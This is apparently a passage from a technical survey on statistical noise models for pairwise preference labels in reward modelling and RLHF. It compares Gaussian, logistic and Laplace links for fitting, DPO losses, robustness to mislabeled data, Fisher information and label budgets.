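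With a 32-billion-parameter base model, the method averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks of reward-model accuracy, while a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model averaged 68.6. The two have different base models, so the higher score may not come from the distributions.

In other cases the distribution describes the reward model more than the judges. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, add a small network to an existing reward model so that it outputs a distribution of scores. They discard the roughly 25% of pairs on which the original reward model's scores contradict the human label, then use its scores on the remaining pairs as training targets. Discarding these pairs removes many of the labels that could have revealed disagreement or error.

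The resulting distributions had an average variance of 3.14 for ordinary chat and 1.58 for reasoning tasks. Their average kurtosis ranged from 2.56 to 3.90 across four kinds of task, compared with 3 for a Gaussian and 6 for a Laplace distribution. The training procedure itself adds Gaussian noise to the original scores, so these values don't show that human judges have nearly Gaussian noise.

### Covariance in Chatbot Arena

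In Chatbot Arena's votes, noise comes from the chatbots' uneven answers, the choice of prompt and the voter's taste. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* models these influences with a covariance matrix for 129 chatbots, using about 1.37 million votes on 3,455 pairs. The probability that one chatbot is preferred to another is a logistic function of their reward gap divided by a spread specific to that pair. The paper presents strong stochastic transitivity as a principle for such models: if A is usually preferred to B, and B to C, then A should be preferred to C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Its own extension guarantees only the smaller rate.

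A full covariance matrix for 129 chatbots would have 8,385 entries, so the paper uses a simpler form,

Σ = D + ΛΛᵀ.

D contains a separate variance for each chatbot, and Λ has three columns that describe influences shared between chatbots. With ties counted as half a win, adding this covariance to Bradley-Terry increases the number of parameters from 129 to 645 and reduces the typical error in the predicted number of wins per pair from 29.7 to 17.4 on the data used for fitting.

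Almost none of that improvement carries over to new data. When the paper fits the models to 90% of the data and predicts the rest, the error falls only from 27.4 to 27.1, and the divergence between predicted and observed probabilities gets slightly worse. Using separate variances without shared influences does not help either, with a held-out error of 27.6. The covariance still affects the rankings, mostly among weaker chatbots, so a change in ranking is not by itself evidence of a better statistical model.

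The paper also groups chatbots into tiers by the size of Δ/s, and notes that the tiers follow the ranking even though the clustering method does not use the scores directly. This is not very surprising, because Δ is the difference between two scores. The spreads alone would be more informative about how similar two chatbots are. A small spread suggests that they do well and badly on the same prompts or with the same voters, not that the people who compared them were especially careful.

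## Fitting rewards under each noise family

Fitting a preference model means finding the latent rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. The procedure is the same for every noise family except for the function F.

### A table of answers

Suppose judges compare answers A, B and C, a hundred times per pair. They prefer A to B 73 times, B to C 80 times and A to C 92 times. The analyst fixes the origin by either setting C's reward to zero or making the rewards average zero, then fixes the unit by setting the spread of every pair to 1. The Gaussian link is then Φ(Δ), and the other links have the scales used earlier, which are 0.551 for the logistic, b = 0.5 for the independent-Laplace and b = 0.707 for the Laplace.

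Each label has a loss of −log F(Δ), where Δ is the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other. The probability of all the labels together is the product of these F values, so choosing the rewards with the lowest total loss also makes the labels most probable, which is maximum likelihood estimation.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the noise is independent across comparisons. In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) simulated 80 comparisons among 16 room temperatures, with each temperature's error held fixed throughout. A model with independent noise for every label fitted these errors as if they were real preferences and was far too confident. The problem does not arise if each answer appears in only one comparison, as is common in language-model data.

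For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the reward gap equals F⁻¹ of the observed preference rate. With three answers, two independent gaps have to account for three preference rates, so a numerical search finds the minimum.

| Link | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | Predicted rate, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.600 | 0.828 | 92.3% |
| Logistic | 0.555 | 0.773 | 91.8% |
| Independent-Laplace | 0.534 | 0.756 | 91.3% |
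| Laplace | 0.470 | 0.700 | 90.4% |

The search has converged when a small change to any reward no longer lowers the loss. Convergence is especially easy to check with the logistic link, because each answer's predicted number of wins equals its observed number at the minimum, here 165 for A. The other links weight the three rates differently, so the predicted and observed totals match only approximately.

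Fitted rewards can become infinite when one answer always beats another. Thurstone's original method averages Φ⁻¹ of the observed shares, which is infinite for a share of 0 or 1. Tsukida and Gupta recommend maximum likelihood instead and argue that the remaining comparisons keep the rewards finite. They are right if the winning answer loses to some other answer. But if A wins every comparison, raising its reward always lowers the loss, so the search never converges under any of the four links. The same happens with a group of answers that never lose to any answer outside the group.

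Adding half of each squared reward to the loss prevents this, and is equivalent to placing a standard Gaussian prior on each reward. Tsukida and Gupta suggest adding this term if the items are at least a standard deviation apart. In their simulations with ten items and 25 judgements per pair, Thurstone's method became less accurate as the items moved apart, while the maximum likelihood methods performed better.

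### Neural reward models

A table with a separate reward for each answer cannot score an answer that nobody has compared. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that language-model datasets often have only N/2 comparisons for N answers, too few to estimate each reward separately. A neural network therefore computes the reward from the text. For each label, the training program scores both answers with the same network, subtracts the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's to get Δ, and adjusts the network's parameters to lower −log F(Δ).

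The loss falls at a rate of f(Δ)/F(Δ) as the gap grows, where f, the slope of F, is the density of the noise difference. This rate is the label's pull on the gap. To update a parameter, the program multiplies the pull by the difference between that parameter's effects on the two scores, so the link affects training only through the weight it gives each pair. In the table, x is |Δ|/b, and a negative Δ means that the label contradicts the fitted rewards.

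| Link | Loss for Δ < 0 | Pull for Δ < 0 | Pull for Δ ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, spread 1 | −log Φ(Δ) | φ(Δ)/Φ(Δ) | φ(Δ)/Φ(Δ) |
| Logistic, scale 1 | log(1 + exp(−Δ)) | 1/(1 + exp(Δ)) | 1/(1 + exp(Δ)) |
| Laplace | log 2 + x | 1/b | 1/(b(2exp(x) − 1)) |
| Independent-Laplace | log 2 + x − log(1 + x/2) | (1 + x)/(b(2 + x)) | (1 + x)/(b(4exp(x) − 2 − x)) |

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density. The Gaussian loss needs a dedicated function for log Φ, because in 32-bit arithmetic Φ rounds to zero when its argument is below about −14, and its logarithm becomes infinite.

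Convergence is harder to check for a network than for a table of rewards. The loss is convex in the rewards but not in the network's parameters, and Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that training finds the global minimum. They prove that the network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as data accumulate, provided training ends close enough to that minimum. With one label per pair, a large network may also fit every training label and then keep lowering the loss by widening all the gaps between rewards. A falling training loss then does not indicate better rewards, so it is safer to stop when the loss on held-out labels stops falling.

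Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so an ordinary classifier could replace Bradley-Terry. The right order is enough for picking the best of several answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between their rewards.

Predicting preferences from the difference between two rewards helps with any link function. Benavoli and Azzimonti trained three models on 130 simulated comparisons of temperature and humidity. The model based on reward differences predicted 95% of new preferences correctly, compared with 86% and 85% for two classifiers that took each pair as a single input. The test favoured the reward-difference model because the simulated judge had a single reward function.

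### DPO with another link

DPO's formula for the reward gap does not involve the judge's noise, so a programmer can use another noise family by replacing only the logistic function in the loss with another F.

Reinforcement learning on a reward model maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The best possible model gives an answer y the probability

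π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model and Z makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ log Z.

Two answers to the same prompt share Z, so it cancels when we subtract their rewards. The reward gap is λD, where D is the difference between the two log-ratios. Dividing λ by the judge's noise scale gives β, and the loss for each label is −log F(βD), or −log Φ(βD) for Gaussian noise.

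Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that this substitution works for any loss that depends only on the reward gap. A model that globally minimises the DPO-style loss is the same model that reinforcement learning would ideally reach from a reward function that minimises the original loss. They also warned that the result applies only to global minima, and that a step that lowers the loss need not keep the KL divergence under control.

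The gradient of the loss with respect to D has magnitude β·f(βD)/F(βD), so β affects the size of the updates as well as the assumed noise. Training starts from the reference model, where D is zero and the gradient is 0.5β for the logistic link and 0.8β for the Gaussian. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* describes the Gaussian loss as 1.6 times as steep at the start, which holds only when both links use the same β. If the Gaussian β is lowered from 0.1 to 0.055 to match the spreads, while the logistic β stays at 0.1, the Gaussian gradient starts about 12% smaller than the logistic one.

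The extra factor of β can mislead anyone who compares links at a fixed learning rate. In the same paper's experiment with ordinary DPO and plain gradient descent, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 let the model move further from the reference, and the KL divergence rose from 0.54 to 0.83 per token. At much smaller values, the model hardly moved because the updates were too weak. For any link, dividing the loss by β removes this factor without moving the minimum.

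Tang and colleagues compared six losses on a summarisation task, including the logistic, squared and hinge losses. All reached similar peak performance at a similar KL divergence, although the best β differed by about a factor of ten. None of the six used a Gaussian or Laplace link, so this is only indirect evidence about noise families. The mathematics also gives a reason to expect similar results from symmetric links with smooth densities. Near D = 0, the loss for such a link has slope −2f(0) and curvature 4f(0)², in units of βD. Two of these links with the same f(0) therefore give nearly identical updates until the model has moved some way from the reference. The Laplace link is an exception because its density has a sharp peak at zero.

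### One wrong label

Suppose A's fitted reward is four spreads above B's, and an annotator who prefers A clicks B by mistake. The label then has a gap of −4. The table gives the loss and pull of this mistaken label, as well as the pull of a correct label on the same pair and of a label on a tied pair.

| | Gaussian | Logistic | Independent-Laplace | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the wrong label | 10.36 | 7.26 | 7.08 | 6.35 |
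| Pull of the wrong label | 4.23 | 1.81 | 1.80 | 1.41 |
| Pull of a label on a tied pair | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Pull of a correct label | 0.0001 | 0.0013 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |

The Gaussian loss on a contradicted label grows roughly as half the square of the gap, so its gradient also grows with the gap. The other three losses grow linearly, and their gradients are bounded. At a gap of −8, the loss is 35.0 under the Gaussian link and 14.5 under the logistic.

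Under the Gaussian link, the wrong label produces a gradient 5.3 times as large as a label on a tied pair does. This ratio never exceeds 2 under the logistic and independent-Laplace links, however large the reward gap, and is always 1 under the Laplace link.

Suppose a hundred labels compare A with a reference answer of known reward and split 50–50. One further label then mistakenly ranks A below an answer known to be 4 spreads worse than the reference. A's estimated reward falls by 0.065 spreads under the Gaussian link, 0.022 under the logistic, 0.018 under the independent-Laplace and 0.007 under the Laplace.

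The strong Gaussian pull is appropriate if the noise is Gaussian, because an upset at a gap of 4 spreads is so rare that it is good evidence of a smaller true gap. An upset caused by a slip of the mouse is not good evidence of this, because slips are equally likely at any gap.

An analyst who expects a fraction ε of labels to be recorded wrongly can include these errors in the link, so that the preference probability becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)F(Δ). With ε = 0.01, the gradient from the wrong label under the Gaussian link falls in size from 4.23 to 0.013. However, the loss is no longer convex, because it levels off at −log ε when the fitted rewards strongly contradict a label.

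Robust DPO keeps the original link and corrects the loss instead. If L(Δ) is the ordinary loss, the corrected loss in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is

[(1 − ε)L(Δ) − εL(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

For the logistic link, L(−Δ) equals L(Δ) + Δ, so the formula simplifies to L(Δ) − εΔ/(1 − 2ε). Every label, right or wrong, therefore gets the same additional pull of ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 for ε = 0.1. The correction works on average because correct labels outnumber wrong ones. If all the labels on a pair agree, the corrected loss falls without bound as the gap grows, so training needs another way to limit the gap. Under the Gaussian link, the loss falls faster, with the square of the gap.

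Both corrections assume that slips are random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested training methods on data in which label flips depended on answer length. When at least 20% of the labels were wrong, a method with an explicit noise model did worse than plain DPO. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose margins appear fragile, deteriorated more gradually.

### Log-concavity and curvature

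If the link F is log-concave, like the noise densities discussed earlier, the loss −log F is convex. A sum of convex losses is also convex, so the total loss has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. Tsukida and Gupta include a proof that a smooth log-concave density has a log-concave cumulative distribution, so the Gaussian link is log-concave. The other three links are too.

Many theorems about estimation error require more than log-concavity. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) assumes strong log-concavity, meaning that the second derivative of −log F is at least some positive number γ at every possible gap. It also assumes that a chain of comparisons connects any two items. Its guarantee for maximum likelihood weakens as γ shrinks and does not apply when γ is zero.

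The rewards must also lie within known bounds, because very large gaps between them are so hard to measure that the worst-case error would otherwise have no limit. The second derivative, or curvature, has the following values at a spread of 1.

| Gap of the label | Gaussian | Logistic | Independent-Laplace | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.953 | 0.0023 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.637 | 0.822 | 1.000 | jumps from 0 to 4 |
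| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.0023 | 0.0027 | 0.0035 |

The Laplace loss is linear on a contradicted label, so its curvature there is zero and the Laplace link fails the assumption. The independent-Laplace loss has a curvature of 1/(2 + x)² there, in units of 1/b². This curvature shrinks as the gap grows but stays positive, so the independent-Laplace link satisfies the assumption on any bounded range.

A larger γ does not necessarily mean a better link. For gaps between −4 and 4, the Gaussian has the smallest γ of the three links that pass, because its loss is very flat for labels that agree with the fit.

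The linear part of the Laplace loss can leave a reward undetermined. Suppose many labels have fixed A's reward at 4 and C's at 0, and B has only two labels, in which the judge preferred C to B and B to A. If B's reward t is between 0 and 4, both labels are upsets, with Laplace losses of log 2 + t/b and log 2 + (4 − t)/b. The sum doesn't depend on t, so every reward from 0 to 4 fits equally well. The other three links all put B at 2. The Gaussian link favours 2 most strongly, with a total loss of 7.57 there and 11.05 at either end of the range. The logistic link has a total loss of 7.31 at 2 and 7.95 at either end.

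A third label in which B beats C moves B to 4, level with A, under the Laplace link, but moves it by only 0.03 under the Gaussian link. Such cases become less likely as labels accumulate, because labels that agree with the fit do have curvature. The Fisher information, which averages the curvature over both possible labels, is positive under the Laplace link at every finite gap.

### Predictions under uncertainty

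A single estimate of each reward does not show how uncertain it is. Bayesian fitting instead starts from a belief about the rewards, in the form of a probability distribution, and updates it with the labels. If the belief is Gaussian with covariance matrix C, the gap between A and B has some mean m and a variance of

v = C_AA + C_BB − 2C_AB.

The formula resembles the one for s², but v describes the analyst's uncertainty and shrinks with more data, while s² describes the judge's noise.

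To predict the next label, the analyst has to average F(Δ) over all plausible gaps. For the Gaussian link this takes no integration. The judge prefers A when the noise difference e is below Δ, or equivalently when e − Δ is below zero. Both e and Δ are Gaussian and independent of each other, so e − Δ is Gaussian with mean −m and variance s² + v. Hence

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(m/√(s² + v)).

With m, v and s all equal to 1, the probability is Φ(0.707) = 0.760. Ignoring the uncertainty would give Φ(1) = 0.841. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) uses the Gaussian link because the logistic link would have required a further approximation.

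The Laplace link also has an exact formula. Each side of the link is a constant plus an exponential, and averaging an exponential over part of a Gaussian gives another exponential times a value of Φ. The result is

Φ(m/√v) + ½exp(v/(2b²)) · [exp(m/b) Φ(−m/√v − √v/b) − exp(−m/b) Φ(m/√v − √v/b)].

In the same example the probability is 0.773, compared with 0.878 if one ignores the uncertainty. The independent-Laplace link has a similar but longer formula.

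With the logistic link there is no exact formula, but a common approximation divides m by √(1 + πv/8) before applying the logistic function, with m and v measured in units of the logistic scale. It gives 0.768 here, close to the 0.766 from numerical integration.

The initial belief often comes from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its covariance function gives similar answers similar rewards, so labels on one answer also inform the rewards of others like it. The standard method comes from *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005), which combined this belief with the Gaussian link.

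After the first label, the belief is no longer exactly Gaussian. Suppose the gap Δ between A and B has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the spread is also 1, and the judge prefers A once. Multiplying the initial density by Φ(Δ) and rescaling gives a skewed distribution with mean 0.56 and standard deviation 0.83. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian with mean 0.51 and standard deviation 0.81.

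After the judge prefers A once, the exact probability that it prefers A again is 2/3. A wins both comparisons exactly when the gap is larger than both noise differences. The gap and the two noise differences are independent draws from the same distribution, so this happens with probability 1/3. A wins the first comparison with probability 1/2, so the probability that it also wins the second is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The Laplace approximation gives 0.653.

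Benavoli and Azzimonti explain that under the Gaussian link the exact updated belief is a skew Gaussian process, which can be sampled efficiently. The logistic link has no such known form. They report that sampling is more accurate than symmetric approximations. The Laplace approximation, which is symmetric, is still used, for instance in *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which learns a user's preferences among language models, and in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026). For large datasets, Simpson and Gurevych use another approximation that learns from a small batch of labels at a time, so the computation per step stays fixed as the dataset grows.

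The Laplace approximation works poorly with the Laplace link. It measures certainty by the curvature of the loss at the best fit, and contradicted labels add no curvature. In the example of the two upsets, it would leave the analyst as uncertain about B as before, even though those labels make it unlikely that B's reward is far above A's or far below C's.

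## How many comparisons are needed

Suppose a judge compares the same two answers n times. The share of choices for A varies around the true probability F(Δ) with variance F(Δ)(1 − F(Δ))/n, as in n tosses of a biased coin. Dividing an error in the share by F′(Δ), the slope of the link, turns it into an error in the gap. The estimated gap therefore has a variance of about 1/(n·I(Δ)), where

I(Δ) = F′(Δ)² / [F(Δ)(1 − F(Δ))]

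is the Fisher information of one label.

In the blue-sky example, the share of 73 choices out of 100 has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. With a spread of 1, the estimated gap is 0.61 ± 0.13 under the Gaussian link and 0.44 ± 0.12 under the Laplace link. These estimates differ by more than either standard error, and collecting more labels on this pair would reduce the standard errors but not the difference.

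### The value of one label

The table gives the Fisher information, I(Δ), at a spread of 1. The number in brackets, 100/I(Δ), is how many labels are needed to reduce the standard error of the gap to 0.1.

| Reward gap Δ | Gaussian | Logistic | Independent-Laplace | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 (157) | 0.82 (122) | 1.00 (100) | 2.00 (50) |
| 0.5 | 0.58 (172) | 0.67 (148) | 0.68 (148) | 0.65 (153) |
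| 1 | 0.44 (228) | 0.40 (252) | 0.35 (284) | 0.28 (361) |
| 2 | 0.131 (763) | 0.083 (1,205) | 0.078 (1,274) | 0.061 (1,642) |
| 3 | 0.0146 (6,860) | 0.0141 (7,080) | 0.0153 (6,550) | 0.0145 (6,910) |
| 4 | 0.0006 (177,000) | 0.0023 (43,100) | 0.0027 (36,800) | 0.0035 (28,600) |

Under all four noise families, a label is most informative when the pair is tied, but the information falls at different rates as the gap grows. Going from a tie to a gap of 1 reduces it by 31% under the Gaussian link and 86% under the Laplace link. The Laplace link's large advantage on tied pairs disappears by a gap of about 0.6. The Gaussian link gives the most information for gaps from about 0.8 to nearly 3. At a gap near 3, all four links need roughly 7,000 labels.

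At a gap of 4, the 177,000 Gaussian labels contain about six upsets on average, while the 28,600 Laplace labels contain about fifty. Six are enough because the Gaussian upset rate changes so fast with the gap that even a rough estimate of the rate gives a fairly precise estimate of the gap. The formula is only approximate with so few upsets.

The first row depends on matching the families by spread. If we match them by slope instead, a label on a tied pair gives the same information under all four links, because I(0) is 4F′(0)². The Laplace link still gives far more information than the Gaussian at a gap of 4.

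Recording only which answer won can discard information. If the judge could report the noisy reward difference as a number, one report would carry an information of 1 under Gaussian noise with a spread of 1. A label on a tied pair carries 0.64, or 64% as much. The share is 75% for the logistic link, 84% for the independent-Laplace link and 100% for the Laplace link. A label loses nothing under the Laplace link because, when the gap is zero, the size of a Laplace error adds no information to its sign. Shah and colleagues proved that the errors from numerical scores and pairwise labels shrink at the same rate as data accumulate and differ only by a constant factor, but that factor can become large if the gaps are wide.

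### Which pairs are worth labelling

A standard error of 0.1 is excellent for a gap of 2 but nearly useless for a gap of 0.1. Estimating a gap Δ with a standard error of 10% of its size takes 100/(Δ²I(Δ)) labels, and tied pairs are no longer the best choice for this target.

| | Gaussian | Logistic | Independent-Laplace | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest gap to measure, in spreads | 1.58 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.30 |
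| Preference rate at that gap | 94.2% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Labels for a 10% error | 164 | 228 | 258 | 342 |

The last two rows do not depend on how we match the scales. The best preference rate is nearly the same for both links, but the Laplace link needs about twice as many labels as the Gaussian.

The same calculation applies to a reward model with one feature, such as an answer's length, multiplied by an unknown weight. Comparing two answers of equal length gives no information about the weight, however evenly the judge's choices are split, and comparing two of very different length gives little if the judge always picks the same one.

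With many features, each label adds the matrix x·xᵀ·I(Δ) to the total information, where x is the column of differences between the two answers' features. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the logistic version of this formula to choose which pairs to label. It treats the last layer of a neural reward model as the weights and the layer before it as the features. The paper's preferred rule, D-optimality, picks the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible.

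Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. D-optimality and a variant that accounts for earlier labels performed best and most consistently. Of the other rules, one selected the pairs predicted to be closest to 50–50, and another selected the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. Both use only the predicted gap and ignore whether the features vary.

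Choosing pairs by D-optimality requires their gaps before anyone has labelled them, so Shen and colleagues estimate the gaps with the current reward model and retrain it after each batch. Their rule also assumes the logistic link, since it weights each pair by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference rate. For another link, this weight must be replaced by that link's I(Δ). A pair with a gap of 1 gets 0.69 times the weight of a tied pair under the Gaussian link, 0.48 times under the logistic and 0.14 times under the Laplace, so a Laplace version would concentrate much more on close pairs.

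### How information adds up

The information from repeated labels on one pair adds up. Across several pairs, information combines like electrical conductance in a network. Suppose answers A, B and C have equal rewards and Gaussian noise, with 100 labels on each pair. Estimating the reward gap between A and C from their direct comparisons alone gives a standard error of 0.125. Estimating it through B gives 0.177, because the variances of the two steps add. Combining both estimates gives 0.102.

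Indirect routes are especially useful for large gaps. Under the Gaussian link, measuring a gap of 4 directly to within 0.1 takes 177,000 labels. Using two intermediate answers to divide it into three steps of 1.33 reduces the total to about 2,800. The saving is smaller under the Laplace link, from 28,600 labels to about 5,500. Three steps are best for all four families because each step is then close to the easiest gap to measure.

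Shah and colleagues studied how the pattern of comparisons affects the error when the analyst chooses the pairs in advance. They derived minimax bounds, which limit the worst-case error of the best possible estimator. For d answers and n labels, the sum of the squared errors is of order d²/n for the best patterns. These include comparing every pair, comparing every answer with one reference, and using an expander, in which each answer is compared with only a few others but many comparisons link the two halves however the answers are divided.

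A path, a cycle and a barbell all have a worst-case error between d³/n and d⁴/n. In a path, each answer is compared only with its neighbours. A barbell consists of two thoroughly compared halves joined by a single pair. In all three, the estimates of some gaps depend on long chains of comparisons or on one bottleneck.

Comparing every chatbot with one reference is a common way to rank them, and it is among the best patterns by these bounds. But the bounds depend on the rewards only through the largest gap allowed, so they don't reflect how much the choice of reference matters in practice. Under the Gaussian link, if every chatbot is 3 spreads better than the reference, each needs about 7,000 labels for a standard error of 0.1. If the reference is of similar quality, each needs about 160.

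For the best patterns of comparisons, the upper and lower bounds depend on d and n in the same way, but their constants also depend on the noise family. The lower bound is proportional to 1/ζ and the upper bound on the average error is proportional to ζ/γ, so their ratio contains ζ²/γ. γ measures the strong log-concavity of the link F, and ζ is the link's slope at zero divided by F(1 − F) at the largest gap. For the Gaussian link, ζ²/γ is 24 if no gap exceeds 1 spread and about 300 billion if gaps can reach 4. For the logistic link, it is 36 and about 180 million. The upper bound again doesn't apply to the Laplace link, because its γ is 0. These results are much more useful for choosing the pattern of comparisons than for choosing the size of a dataset.

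With enough labels, any connected pattern of comparisons reveals all the rewards if the noise family is known. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that many connected patterns fail without that assumption. For example, if a judge presses the wrong button one time in ten regardless of the answers, comparing each answer with one reference shows which answers beat the reference, but no number of labels would show how those answers rank among themselves.

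### The noise family and the average error

Vojnovic and Yun calculated that when the rewards are nearly equal and the pairs are random, the average squared error per item is roughly a constant times the number of items divided by the number of labels. The constant depends on the noise family. With a standard deviation of 1 for each item's noise, it is 1.57 for Gaussian noise, 1.22 for Gumbel noise (the logistic link) and 1.00 for independent Laplace noise. These constants have the same proportions as the first row of the Fisher information table. To estimate the rewards of 100 answers with a typical error of 0.1, an analyst needs at least 15,400 labels with Gaussian noise, 11,900 with Gumbel noise and 9,800 with Laplace noise.

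Vojnovic and Yun present their results as a challenge to studies that found different models of paired comparison equivalent in practice. For pairs, the 57% difference in the number of labels is real but modest. The constants at unit variance show that the noise family matters far more when judges choose the best item from a larger set.

| Noise on each item | Best of 2 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
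| Gaussian | 1.57 | 0.38 |
| Gumbel | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| Laplace | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Uniform | 1.50 | 0.11 |

Gaussian noise goes from the worst of the four to the second best. The winner among ten items tends to have an unusually large error, so the upper tail of the noise matters most. Uniform noise has a hard upper limit, so the leading items are close together and a small advantage in reward often decides the winner. In a simulation with 10 items and 100 choices, Vojnovic and Yun confirmed that the estimation error falls much faster under uniform noise than under Gumbel noise as the set grows. A judge also takes longer to read ten answers than two, and the constants do not include that extra time.

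Vojnovic and Yun also prove how many pairwise labels are enough with high probability. For 100 answers, Gumbel noise and the same precision, their formula gives about 640,000 labels even if the rewards are almost equal, compared with the minimum of 11,900. The proof has to cover unlucky samples and uses loose inequalities, so its result is a poor basis for an annotation budget.

### The slope constant in learning guarantees

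In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the language model's answers and therefore the reward gaps between them. Theorists usually prove first that the learned preference probabilities are close to the true ones, then convert this into a bound on the error in the rewards. The conversion divides by the slope of the link function, so the worst case is the largest possible gap, R, where the slope is smallest.

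*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses κ for the resulting constant, which is the largest value of 1/F′ over all possible gaps. It obtains a number of labels proportional to κ²/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhan, Uehara and colleagues prove a guarantee for any increasing link, also with a factor of κ². We can therefore compare the families by computing κ at a spread of 1.

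| Largest gap R | Gaussian | Logistic | Independent-Laplace | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 7,470 | 782 | 662 | 405 |
| 6 | 165 million | 29,400 | 25,000 | 6,850 |

κ grows like exp(R/b) for the logistic and Laplace links, where b is the scale of the link, and like exp(R²/(2s²)) for the Gaussian. The independent-Laplace link also grows exponentially, apart from a factor of 1 + R/b in its favour. At R = 4, the guarantee for Gaussian noise asks for about 340 times as many labels as the one for Laplace noise.

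Squaring κ exaggerates the difficulty, at least for a single pair, because an upset rate near zero varies less from sample to sample than a rate near one half. The Fisher information I(R) accounts for this. For the logistic link, 1/I(R) is proportional to κ, not κ². At a gap of 4 it is 431, whereas κ² is about 610,000.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, removed the exponential factor for the logistic link by changing which answers the judge compares. Many training methods compare the current model's answer with one from the original reference model. As the current model improves, it comes to win nearly every time, and the labels stop showing which of its own answers are best. Their method, SE-POPO, divides training into about R rounds and uses the model from each round as the opponent in the next. The opponent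 improves by at least a constant amount each round, which divides a large gap into steps, much as the intermediate answers do.

The number of labels in their guarantee grows like R⁷/ε², with R in units of the logistic scale. R⁷ eventually grows more slowly than exp(R), but exp(R) does not overtake it until R is about 21, where upsets are rarer than one in a billion. The choice of opponent may be the more useful lesson. Chen and colleagues trained one model on pairs of its own answers and another on comparisons with the starting model. After three rounds, the two models beat the starting model 91.2% and 89.4% of the time, respectively, and the rewards of the model trained on comparisons with the starting model had barely changed since round two.

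SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, slightly more than repeated rounds of DPO (72.4%) and an earlier exploration method (73.0%), though its answers were also a little longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues proved their result only for the logistic link. The argument depends on a reasonable slope at small gaps, which the Gaussian and Laplace links also have, so a similar strategy should help with those links too. It would help most with Gaussian noise, under which large gaps require the most comparisons.

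Another way to avoid the slope constant is to drop latent rewards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, learn the preference probability for each pair of answers directly, so there is no link to invert. They also use the penalty for moving away from the reference model to reduce the number of labels from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. But their guarantee for existing data contains the factor exp(8/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and this factor exceeds 10³⁴ at λ = 0.1.

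Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for Bradley-Terry with rewards between 0 and 1. This range limits preference rates to at most 73% and the slope constant κ to at most 5.1 in logistic units. κ is missing from the formula only because the assumption keeps it small. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) goes further and bounds the total reward lost over any number of training rounds, when every suboptimal candidate falls short by at least a fixed amount. It still assumes bounded rewards, and the permitted change in an answer's probability grows exponentially with that bound.

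### How much reward the labels can buy

An analyst may care less about accurate rewards than about finding good answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far M labels can raise the average reward if the trained model's KL divergence from the reference may not exceed K. They assume that the rewards of possible answers are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ_r. If every answer suits every prompt, the gain is at most

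σ_r √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2M)}).

If K is large, a thousand labels allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow at most 5.4. This limit does not depend on the judge's noise. The proof assumes only that the labels depend on the rewards of the compared answers and on independent randomness, so the limit holds for Gaussian and Laplace noise as well as for the logistic noise in the paper.

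The noise affects the gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers once and score each answer by its share of wins. The resulting gain is at least a constant times σ_r √(min{K, log √(2M)}), where the constant depends on the ratio of the noise scale to σ_r. For any fixed ratio, the effect of the noise disappears as M and K grow, because each answer's share of wins averages over more comparisons.

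In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 labels to train smaller ones. With noiseless labels and the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best reward achieved. With logistic noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels, it explained 95.1%, and a curve in log M fit equally well. The noisy data therefore support slow growth but don't confirm the square root.

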